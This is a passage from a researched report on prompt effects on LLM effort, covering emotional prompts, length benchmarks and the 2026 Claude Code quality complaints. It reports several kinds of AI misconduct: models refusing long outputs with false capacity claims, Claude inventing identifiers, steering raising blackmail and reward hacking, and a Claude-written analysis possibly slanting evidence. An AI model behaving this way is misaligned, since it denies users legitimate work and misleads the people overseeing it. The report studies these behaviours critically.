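The highest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the best sentence will therefore score about 50 + 1.59 × 5, or 58%. It seems to add 8 points, a relative gain of 16%, but its expected score on 100 new questions is still 50%.

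This error always makes the best sentence look better than it is, so testing more sentences makes the problem worse. The average of the 11 scores doesn't have this bias. A researcher who wants to recommend one sentence can choose it using half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

The inflation is smaller when there are more questions. With 2,100 questions (21 tasks of 100 each), the best useless sentence would score about 1.7 points too high. The inflation is also smaller when the sentences are tested on the same questions and the model answers many of them the same way every time, because the 11 scores then rise and fall together. In Li and colleagues' results, the best sentence beat the average by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Chance could explain much of that gap, but how much depends on whether they picked the best sentence separately for each task, which their description leaves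 unclear.

A sentence that was really better than the others should do well on both sets of tasks, but the one about the user's career scored highest on Instruction Induction and poorly on BIG-Bench. The long sentence that also asks for reasons scored highest on BIG-Bench. Li and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different appeals, but chance would produce the same pattern. Asking for reasons may also help on hard tasks without any emotional appeal.

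### The replication

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, criticized EmotionPrompt for reporting the results of its best-performing sentence. When they averaged the original paper's results across sentences, the gain was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the tasks.

Both figures match the rows for human-written prompts and leave out APE's prompts. Including APE's prompts raises the mean gain on BIG-Bench from the average sentence to 61%, because their starting score is very low. Picking the best sentence therefore explains only about half of the 115%. Most of the rest comes from taking a percentage of a number close to zero. The lower figures are still the better guide for users, who rarely begin with a prompt as poor as APE's.

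Vaugrante and colleagues then ran their own test in June 2024. They chose 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked all 750 by hand for errors. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 at a temperature of 0, adding one of the original sentences at random to each question. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem, much as the Gemini models in the Wharton study replied to a threatening email.

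Accuracy rose by 1%, or about a third of a standard error. The difference in the number of correct answers between the two conditions was not significant (χ² = 0.11, p = .74). The largest gain among the 30 combinations of model and benchmark was 8.7%, for the smaller Llama 3 on common-sense questions, and it was also not significant (p = .16).

With 4,500 answers per condition, this test would probably have detected an average gain of 3 points. However, Vaugrante and colleagues note that recent models score almost perfectly on some of these questions, which leaves little room for improvement. They also used different models and tasks from the original, so their result shows that the gain doesn't generalize well but doesn't rule out that it occurred on the models of 2023. Their criticism that the original study tested models on only 45 tasks is unfair, because most of those tasks contained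 100 questions.

The Wharton study, which tested the career appeal on harder questions, likewise found no reliable gain for most models.

### Emotional tone in newer models

Two papers from April 2026 tested a wider range of emotions. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question. The angry version of one question began, "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" They ran Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at a temperature of 0 on six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

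Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems where the tested models also included OpenAI's gpt-oss, accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.5 points across the 24 combinations of model and emotion. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference. Rewriting the question itself in an emotional style did more harm. Rewrites in a surprised tone lowered accuracy by about 7 to 8 points, probably because they made the problem harder to follow.

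Effects were larger on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's feelings and intentions, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Stronger wording made little difference. On medical exam questions, for example, accuracy barely changed when "I am angry" became "I am extremely angry".

Zhao and colleagues argue that emotion can still be useful because different questions benefit from different emotions. They trained a small network, EmotionRL, to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On five benchmarks, it matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions, with modest gains. They trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on another, so these gains are not inflated in the way described above.

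But the experiment did not include unemotional sentences for comparison. Salinas and Morstatter found that a single extra space could change hundreds of a model's answers, so a network that chose among six irrelevant sentences might do just as well. Testing that would show whether the emotion matters or only the change in wording.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested only GPT-4o mini, using 17 human-written and 415 model-written sentences that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity at different strengths. Accuracy on factual questions changed by between −0.1% and +2.2%. The largest gain, 2 points, came from encouragement. Scores without any emotional sentence ranged from 89% to 93% across the paper's comparisons, so a 2-point gain is hard to distinguish from noise, and the paper reports no significance tests.

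The clearer result was a side effect on how positive the model's feedback was. Patel and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt, then had it judge which feedback was more positive. When the sentence was a model-written encouragement, GPT-4o mini picked the feedback from the emotional prompt 62% of the time for arguments, 73% for mathematics and 61% for poems. When the sentence was a model-written expression of insecurity, it picked that feedback between 22% and 27% of the time.

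The researchers interpret the more positive feedback as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. With human-written encouragement, the figures were 53%, 48% and 39%, so the effect may depend on wording that GPT-4o mini produced. Positive feedback can also be correct. But someone who encourages a model to get a thorough critique may get a kinder one instead.

Both papers, like most of the tests of tips, relied mainly on short answers. The evidence on longer work is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman's judges usually preferred essays and reports written after a direct appeal, but GPT-4 Turbo scored lower on code when Gauthier combined appeals with a tip.

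### Emotion inside the model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotions in the internal computations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they asked the model to write stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and averaged them over each emotion's stories. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, which left one vector (a list of numbers) for each emotion.

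The vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. For example, the vector for "desperate" became active when a user described an eviction notice and 18 months without work, though the message didn't use the word. That vector also makes the model more likely to write "urgent".

Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors to the model's activations, a technique called steering. When they added the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity's description, the model chose that activity more often. When they added the "hostile" vector, the model chose the activity less often. Steering also changed how often the model flattered users, attempted blackmail or engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

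*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar vectors in two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main difference among the vectors corresponded to how pleasant the emotion is (correlations of 0.76 and 0.83), so the result is not specific to Claude.

This work makes it plausible that an emotional prompt affects a model through more than its literal instructions, but it doesn't show that the effect on answer quality is large. Steering changes the activations directly and may be much stronger than one sentence in a prompt. A change in a model's preferences also may not change its work, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they offered models outcomes the models preferred. Reward hacking is the measured behavior closest to low effort, because a program that passes its tests by a trick also leaves the real work undone. Testing the connection to low effort would require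 steering a model while it writes long programs and counting what it leaves out.

### Deadlines

A chat model has no clock, so a deadline in a prompt affects it only as text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) makes this point about an experiment that told models "you will only have 4 seconds to answer". A deadline gives a person less time to think, but this sentence doesn't change how long a model takes to process its input. It can still shorten the model's answer, because people in a hurry usually get shorter replies in the text that models learn from.

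Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They gave six open models 2,017 questions on common sense, mathematics and science, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the urgent version, they added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" They ran each version five times.

| Questions | Average change in length of answers | Change in accuracy |
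|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | −10.6% | Between −0.4 and +0.9 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −8.4% | Between −0.3 and +0.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −5.5% | Between +0.2 and +4.2 points |

Urgency therefore shortened answers by about as much as the supposed December effect or more, without making them less accurate. On the science questions, accuracy rose for all six models. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may keep models from doing unnecessary reasoning in which they can make mistakes. Three of the gains were under half a point, and the set has only 198 questions, so this is weak evidence that urgency improves accuracy, but better evidence that the text the models left out was mostly unnecessary.

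Wang and colleagues call this behavior "temporal empathy", but a simpler explanation is that the models followed an instruction. "Please give me the answer quickly" is close to a request for a short answer, and a model could follow it without any representation of time. Testing a deadline that doesn't mention the answer, such as "my train leaves in ten minutes", would distinguish the two explanations.

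In another experiment, a model had to find a bomb on an 8 × 8 grid, and the countdown ran faster when the model wrote more (for example, 500 tokens could take 5 seconds off the clock). Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out. Qwen 2.5 72B, which wrote little to begin with, hardly changed. Writing less here isn't a sign of low effort, because long reasoning uses up the time the model needs to finish the task.

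Models seem to respond more to urgent wording than to numbers. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated under a time limit. Some pairs saw the seconds remaining at every turn, and others saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The pairs with the reminder closed more deals despite knowing less about the time left. They had also been told what to do, while the pairs with the countdown had to work it out.

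None of these experiments included requests for long programs or documents, where a hurried answer could leave out something the user needs. A model that drops a tenth of its explanation may still answer a science question correctly, but a program missing a tenth of its code probably won't run. A useful test would add different deadlines to long coding requests and count the missing functions.

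## Requests for long answers that come back short

Asking for a set number of words is a simple way to look for low effort, because anyone can count the words in the answer. A short answer has at least three possible causes. The model may be unable to plan and sustain a long text, it may be able to write one but stop early, or it may decline and give a reason. A refusal is visible in the answer, but the other two can produce the same text, so telling them apart takes further tests.

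### Scores in LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of length instructions. It uses 360 tasks in question answering, summarization, reasoning and creative writing, half in English and half in Chinese. It combines each task with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three instructions ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). This gives 10,800 requests, which were sent to 26 models.

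For "equal to", the score depends on the relative deviation from the target:

deviation = (actual length − target) / target

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if it is too long

An answer that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is half the requested length scores 8. Answers that are too long lose fewer points, because a user can delete extra text but has to write whatever is missing. The table gives the average "equal to" scores of some of the models.

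| Model | 512 words | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.9 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 72.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5 | 65.2 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

GPT-4o's score falls sharply for targets above 1,024 words because its answers stop getting longer. Its average deviation from the target was 43% at 2,048 words, 70% at 4,096 and 86% at 8,192. If nearly all of those answers were too short, they averaged about 1,170, 1,230 and 1,150 words. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives 1,300 to 1,450 words at all three targets. Each model seems to have had a usual length for long answers, which barely changed when the target quadrupled.

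Token limits distort some models' scores in the last column. Nine of the 26 models could produce at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, and a perfect answer cut off at that point would score only about 29. Cut-offs don't explain the results for GPT-4o, whose limit was twice as high, or DeepSeek-R1, which stopped far short of its limit.

OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average score (75.4), but its score dropped sharply when the requested length was 8,192 words. When the request was worded as "at least" instead of "equal to", it scored 76.2 at that length, and its answers fell short by only 12% on average. This is a clear case of low effort, because o3-mini could often write 7,000 words or more, but whether it did depended on the wording of the request.

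### Refusing because of length

Refusals account for much of o3-mini's drop. Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". They counted an answer with such a phrase as a "direct refusal" if it had fewer than 100 words, and as a "refusal with attempt" if it was longer. They call both "lazy generation strategies".

One direct refusal from o3-mini read, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a refusal that included an attempt, o1-mini replied that an 8,192-word piece was too long for a single response, offered to write it in parts, and began the story.

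With "equal to" instructions, both kinds were negligible up to 1,024 words and stayed below 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words, they averaged more than 10% across models. The rates for o1-mini and o3-mini were each close to 50%, though o3-mini mostly refused directly and o1-mini mostly made an attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B also refused much more often at this length, while the Llama models had the lowest rates.

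These rates are approximate. A third of the tasks are creative, and a long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" could count as a refusal with attempt. The search also misses every answer that stops early without refusing, which is the more common failure. GPT-4o's answers averaged about a seventh of the requested 8,192 words, though its refusal rate was well below o3-mini's.

The models' reasons for writing less were often false. In one response, o1-mini could write up to 65,536 tokens and o3-mini up to 100,000, several times what an 8,192-word story needs. Occasionally the objection was sensible. Asked for an 8,192-character summary of a press briefing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected that a summary should be concise and wrote a short one.

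Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safety training had the side effect of teaching its models to decline requests for very long answers. They also tested four base models, which had no such training, by giving them sample exchanges to imitate.

| Base model | Average length, for a target of 8,192 | Direct refusals | Refusals with attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,090 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
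| GLM-4-9B | 567 | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 913 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1,077 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

They conclude that both short answers and refusals come mainly from the initial training on text. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the short sample exchanges could have led the models to write short answers. The table does show that a model without safety training can refuse a request because the answer would be too long, perhaps because its training text included chatbot conversations.

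### Ma and Liu's prompts

LIFEBench compares an answer with its target length, whereas Ma and Liu compared two answers from the same model. They also changed the temperature between the two answers, used only three prompts, and reported only five combinations of model and prompt.

Answers were longer with the instruction to be exhaustive in four of the five cases. On a question about the foundations of quantum mechanics, GPT-4o went from 313 to 552 words and DeepSeek's reasoning model from 152 to 414. Without the instruction, both left out Bell's inequalities, which the prompt had asked them to explain. The exception was GPT-4o's list of challenges in AI alignment, which was slightly shorter with the instruction.

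GPT-4o's default essay was a third of the requested 1,000 words, which looks unusual for the model. In LIFEBench, GPT-4o missed a 1,024-word target by only 12% on average. The wording of the prompt or a different version of GPT-4o might explain the gap.

In LIFEBench, models tended to write too much when the target was very short and too little when it was long. Ma and Liu suggest that training gives models a general bias towards brevity, but that should make answers too short at every target. The results instead suggest that models tend towards a usual length, which they may have learned from their training examples.

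### The lengths of the training examples

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the longest answers in a model's fine-tuning data limit how much it writes. They first asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than about 2,000 words, although their token limits allowed more.

One base model, GLM-4-9B, was fine-tuned on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples. Each version left out answers above a certain length.

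| Longest answer kept | Share of the examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most informative because their training sets were almost identical. The sets differ by 1.9% of the examples, or about 3,400 answers, yet the longest output doubled. The base model's initial training had included much longer documents, but not long answers to a user.

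Models probably learn to stop early from the stop marker that ends every training example. If no answer in the data runs past 2,000 words, the model never learns to continue a reply beyond that point, and it repeatedly learns to end one sooner. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they measured the probability of the stop marker in open models. For targets up to 2,048 words, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B gave the marker a lower probability when the request was for a longer text. At the longest targets, this pattern often disappeared or reversed.

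Bai and colleagues also tried the opposite change, adding 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the 180,000. The resulting models, called LongWriter, wrote more than 10,000 words. The two experiments are good evidence that the length of answers in the training data can cause short answers. Whether this happened in GPT-4o is less certain, because OpenAI has not published its training data. Training length also can't easily explain why GPT-4 Turbo omitted code in Aider's refactoring tasks, where the methods were far shorter than 2,000 words.

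Later work supports part of this account. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) repeats the estimate that answers over 2,000 words make up about 0.1% of chat fine-tuning data, and emphasizes the quality of the added examples. In LIFEBench, the LongWriter version of GLM-4-9B scored 33.7 at a target of 8,192 words, while the ordinary chat version scored 1.6. At 1,024 words, the LongWriter version scored 30.3 and missed the target by 66% on average, while the chat version scored 58.4 and missed it by 16%. The long examples made the model write more but did not make it better at matching the requested length.

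*LARFT* (2026) points to a different bottleneck, models' lack of an internal measure of length. LIFEBench also has evidence of this. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to report the length of their own answers, GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number even when the answer was much longer or shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to count in its reasoning. For one 1,024-word story, it wrote 5,910 words of drafts and tallies, but it still counted the nine words of "It looked like the perfect day for the beach" as ten.

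The two explanations are compatible. Training examples could set the length at which a model usually stops, and without a reliable count of how much it has written, the model can't correct for the difference between that length and the one requested.

### Telling the causes apart

The clearest way to test whether a model can write a long text is to change how it produces one and check the quality of the extra text.

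| Cause | What the answer looks like | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't plan or sustain a long text | Short, repetitive or missing its middle sections | The text gets worse when the model continues, even with an outline |
| The model can write more but stops | Short but apparently finished, with no explanation | The model writes a good long text when given an outline or kept from stopping |
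| The model declines | A statement that the request is too long | The refusal itself, and success after rewording shows that the stated reason was wrong |

Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence that GPT-4o could write more. They had GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs one at a time, with the earlier ones included in the prompt. Its longest output rose from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. On requests for 4,000 words or more, a GPT-4o judge gave these texts a quality rating of 87.5, compared with 85.3 for GPT-4o's ordinary short answers. GPT-4o wrote the plan itself, so an inability to plan can't explain why its single answers were short. The texts written this way sometimes repeated points from earlier paragraphs.

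In LIFEBench, outlines written by people had a similar effect. At 8,192 words, four models scored between 1.7 and 12.3 without these outlines and between 66.6 and 76.4 with them. The comparison favors the outlines somewhat, because the scores with outlines cover only creative writing and the scores without them cover all four kinds of task, but the gain is too large for that to explain it.

An outline gives the model both a plan and a list of what remains to be written, so we can't tell from it which of the two was missing. Preventing the model from stopping is a more direct test. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts of 100 sections and about 20,000 words, five times each. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words. They then blocked its stop marker until the last section, banned closing phrases such as "I hope these", and raised the probability of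 the next section's title whenever a section reached its target length.

With the same weights, Qwen2.5-7B now wrote 15,651 words, about 35 times as many. A language model judge gave both versions' stories 86.7%. This is strong evidence that the model had been stopping early, though the method also supplied the structure by steering it from one title to the next. The 148% gain that He and colleagues report is relative to the LongWriter version of Llama 3.1 8B.

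That LongWriter model shows what inability can look like. It wrote 6,320 words on average, more than any other model without the new method, but its output was often repetitive and only 33% of its code sections were correct. Its length also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 2,866 words). In LIFEBench, answers of more than 8,192 words from several smaller open models were often meaningless repetition.

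Models can also skip the middle of a task. When He and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for 40 sections, it wrote the first few and then jumped to the last. They recorded the model's attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens) to the instructions as it wrote. Attention normally peaked at the start of each section, and an unusually large peak came just before the jump. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention to the instructions fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. He and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations, not proof of a cause.

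They also suggest that some models stop early because the prompt no longer fits in the context window. That seems unlikely for answers of a few hundred words, which take up a tiny part of the window.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two of the 100 sections in every run, and its length varied by only about 3 words around an average of 176. This consistency does not prove that the model had reached its limit, because a model with a firm habit of stopping early would give the same result. He et al. report the effect of blocking the stop marker only for open models, so the cause of Claude's short answers remains unclear.

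This study appeared in 2026, but it tested models from 2025 or earlier, as did LIFEBench. Nobody appears to have published comparable results for models released in 2026. Longer answers in their training data may have removed the limit of about 2,000 words, but these models could still respond differently to "equal to" and "at least". Running LIFEBench's 10,800 requests on them would test this directly.

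## The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to carry out one request, so low effort can be harder to spot in its work than in an essay that is too short. The agent may edit a file without reading the surrounding code, or stop halfway through the job to ask whether to continue. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about such behavior for weeks. Anthropic at first pointed them to a setting they could change. On 23 April it published a post-mortem that traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the product.

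Claude Code came out in early 2025. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a command-line agent that can read, write and run code on its own. The program sends the conversation to a Claude model, which replies with text or a tool call. When the model calls a tool, the program runs it and sends the conversation back with the result, and the loop repeats. Claude Code is therefore a harness, the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory, so Anthropic can change how the agent behaves without changing the model's weights.

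### Effort and adaptive thinking

Claude models can write out their reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer or call a tool. Claude Code influences how much they think by sending an effort level with each request. According to Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the default level in Claude Code was high when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

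Opus 4.6 also introduced adaptive thinking, in which the amount of reasoning varies from turn to turn instead of following a fixed budget. On each turn the model either reasons first or answers directly. This saves time on simple requests such as renaming a variable, but the model can also skip reasoning on a turn that needs it.

The effort default was Anthropic's choice, not the model's. A user who never opened the menu got whatever level Anthropic had picked.

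### From the first complaints to the post-mortem

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the release note, which called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the setting. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, repeated the instructions on X two days later. Fortune's reporter Nolan wrote that Anthropic made the change quietly, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced it in the release note and in a dialog inside the program. But Anthropic presented the new default as an improvement, and users could easily miss that it gave up some quality.

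Over the following weeks, users reported that Claude Code ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on long tasks. Some blamed the new default, but it can't explain every complaint. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set effort to max and still found the tool "extremely sloppy".

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed an issue in Claude Code's GitHub repository. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the issue's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". She posted as StellarAccident, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that readers identified her because she had linked to that account on LinkedIn. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering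 tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

Cherny replied that part of the analysis probably rested on a misreading of the data. He wrote that Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself. He also pointed to adaptive thinking and the medium default effort level. Anthropic closed the issue.

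Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that by mid-April users were sharing side-by-side outputs and benchmark results that they said proved a decline. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic referred it to Cherny's post of 6 March. The post-mortem appeared a week later, about seven weeks after the first change, as Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev.

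### Laurenzo's data

Laurenzo's issue drew on 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (separate stretches of reasoning in a session). The data seem to come from the sessions of one engineer, Ben Vanik, who published the same totals on GitHub in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and described the report as Claude's analysis of his own logs. His work was mostly systems programming, including GPU drivers, and the logs run from 30 January to 1 April.

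The report's central measure is the number of files Claude read per edit. An agent is less likely to break something when it changes a function if it has read the function's tests and the code that calls it. Claude's reads per edit fell from 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The table shows the weekly figures alongside the changes at Anthropic.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
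|---|---|---|
| 26 January (from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | Early February: adaptive thinking, with Opus 4.6 |
| 9 February | 5.2 | |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; Anthropic starts to hide thinking |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All thinking hidden by 12 March |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that discarded reasoning |
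| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The report also estimates how long the model's thinking was after Anthropic hid it. Claude Code's logs store a string of characters called a signature with each thinking block, and the signatures remained after the text disappeared. In 7,146 blocks whose text was still visible, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the text, so it could be used to estimate the length of the hidden thinking. By this estimate, the median block had about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

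The report mainly claims that quality fell just as Anthropic hid the thinking. Its own figures support Cherny on this point, because the estimated length of the thinking hardly changed between early March, when nearly all of it was visible, and the period after 12 March, when none was. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort the day before it began hiding the text, so the lower effort could also explain any drop in quality at that time.

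The large fall in thinking came in February, when Vanik could still see the text. Adaptive thinking is a likely cause, since it lets the model think less on some turns. A shorter median would be harmless if the model thought less only on easy turns, but a median over thinking blocks can't show whether it did, and it leaves out turns with no reasoning.

### How far to trust the analysis

The baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. It covers only two weeks, and Anthropic released a new model during them, so some of the early sessions probably ran on the previous one. Vanik's January logs, which held most of his work, were gone; he writes that Claude deleted them. In the report, 72 edits in the first period were made without a recent read of the file. These are given as 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of only about 1,160. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for 8 to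 23 March.

Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a single project, and in early March he ran between five and ten or more across ten projects. Reading per edit depends on the task, because an agent has to explore unfamiliar code but can make a series of edits to code it has just read. The logs can't show whether a change in reading per edit came from a lazier model or a different mix of work.

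By the report's count, the share of edits without a recent read of the file rose to 33.7%. Many of these edits were probably to files that Claude had read earlier in the session. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, a change on 1 April let the editing tool work on files that Claude had viewed in other ways, "without requiring a separate `Read` call first", so until then the tool must have required one. The reading might still have been too long ago to help, especially in a long session.

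TechRadar also repeated a figure from Vanik's "stop hook", a script that runs when Claude tries to end its turn. The script searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and forced Claude to keep working if it found one. It did this 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script because of the problems and added each phrase after an incident, so there may be no earlier cases only because the script was not yet running. It also fired on "known issue" and "existing bug", which are sometimes accurate descriptions.

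Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint is about, wrote the analysis. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but a chat model asked by a frustrated user to document a decline may well select and word the evidence to fit. The text ends with a plea to Anthropic, "Please give me back my ability to think", which is not evidence about the model's reasoning. The stop hook's numbers are also inconsistent, with a total of 173 but five categories that sum to 149 and daily counts that sum to 176.

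The report counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of the 80-fold rise to repeated failures. The February count looks too low. The tool statistics imply about 16,000 tool calls by 12 February, or roughly ten for every request in the whole month, but agents usually make only one or a few per request. The estimate that poor quality multiplied the cost of Vanik's work therefore has little support.

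Even so, Vanik's experience got worse. He interrupted Claude 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the first period, 5.9 times from 8 to 23 March and 11.4 times in the last days of the logs. Running more sessions might explain some interruptions, but a twelvefold increase would be surprising if Claude's work had stayed as good.

### Turns with no reasoning

The best evidence of low effort by the model came from Cherny. A user on the forum Hacker News had sent Anthropic identifiers for five sessions that had gone badly, and Cherny read the transcripts. Posting as bcherny, he reported that every request in these sessions had used high effort, so the medium default had not caused the failures. Claude had made up a version number for the payment company Stripe's API, part of a git commit's identifier, and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made these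 up, and its answers on the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

This comparison holds the model, the session and the effort level fixed, which isn't possible with Laurenzo's data. But it covers only five transcripts, which a user had picked because they were bad, and Cherny compared different turns, not the same turn with and without reasoning. Reasoning might have led Claude to look up the commit identifier, which a coding agent can do with one command, but it would not have given Claude the identifier.

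Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning. As a temporary fix, he recommended a setting that turns it off and gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. One user replied that this made a huge difference. Another, who appears to have sent the transcripts, turned adaptive thinking off and soon reported similar failures, including one in which Claude invented an answer without looking anything up. This suggests adaptive thinking was not the only cause, at least for him.

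Commenters noticed that Cherny had said this on a forum while the GitHub issue stayed closed. One of them defended him, saying that the two replies were five hours apart and that new data had arrived in between.

### The default effort level

Anthropic's post-mortem begins with the 4 March change from high to medium effort, which affected Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort slightly lowered intelligence on most tasks, but it greatly shortened waits and made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

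When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added a startup notice and an effort selector. Most users stayed on medium, the default, even though they could choose high effort at any time. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers who used Cowork (Anthropic's agent for other kinds of work) or the desktop version of Claude could not change the default.

The reversal that Anthropic dates to 7 April applied to only some users. According to that day's changelog, Anthropic restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud provider. It did not raise the default for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans until 22 April. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* reproduces the release note, and Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms the change.

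For Max subscribers who stayed on Opus 4.6, the lower default therefore lasted 49 days, not 34. It was still in place after 20 April, the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues. Those who moved to Opus 4.7 after its release on 16 April started at "xhigh", a new level between high and max. In May, Anthropic set the default for Opus 4.8 to high (Anthropic, 2026), although the same label can mean different amounts of thinking on different models.

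### The bug that discarded reasoning

The second cause was an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, so Anthropic stores the processed text for a while, a method called prompt caching, and the next request only has to process what is new. After a long pause the stored version expires, and the model must process everything again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which a session with 900,000 tokens sits idle for an hour and the next message uses up a significant share of the user's allowance.

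Anthropic's solution, released on 26 March, was to delete old thinking when a user returned after more than an hour. Claude Code should have done this once per pause and then kept the full history again. But the instruction stayed on for the rest of the session, so the API kept only the most recent block of reasoning on every request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude also lost the reasoning behind its current step.

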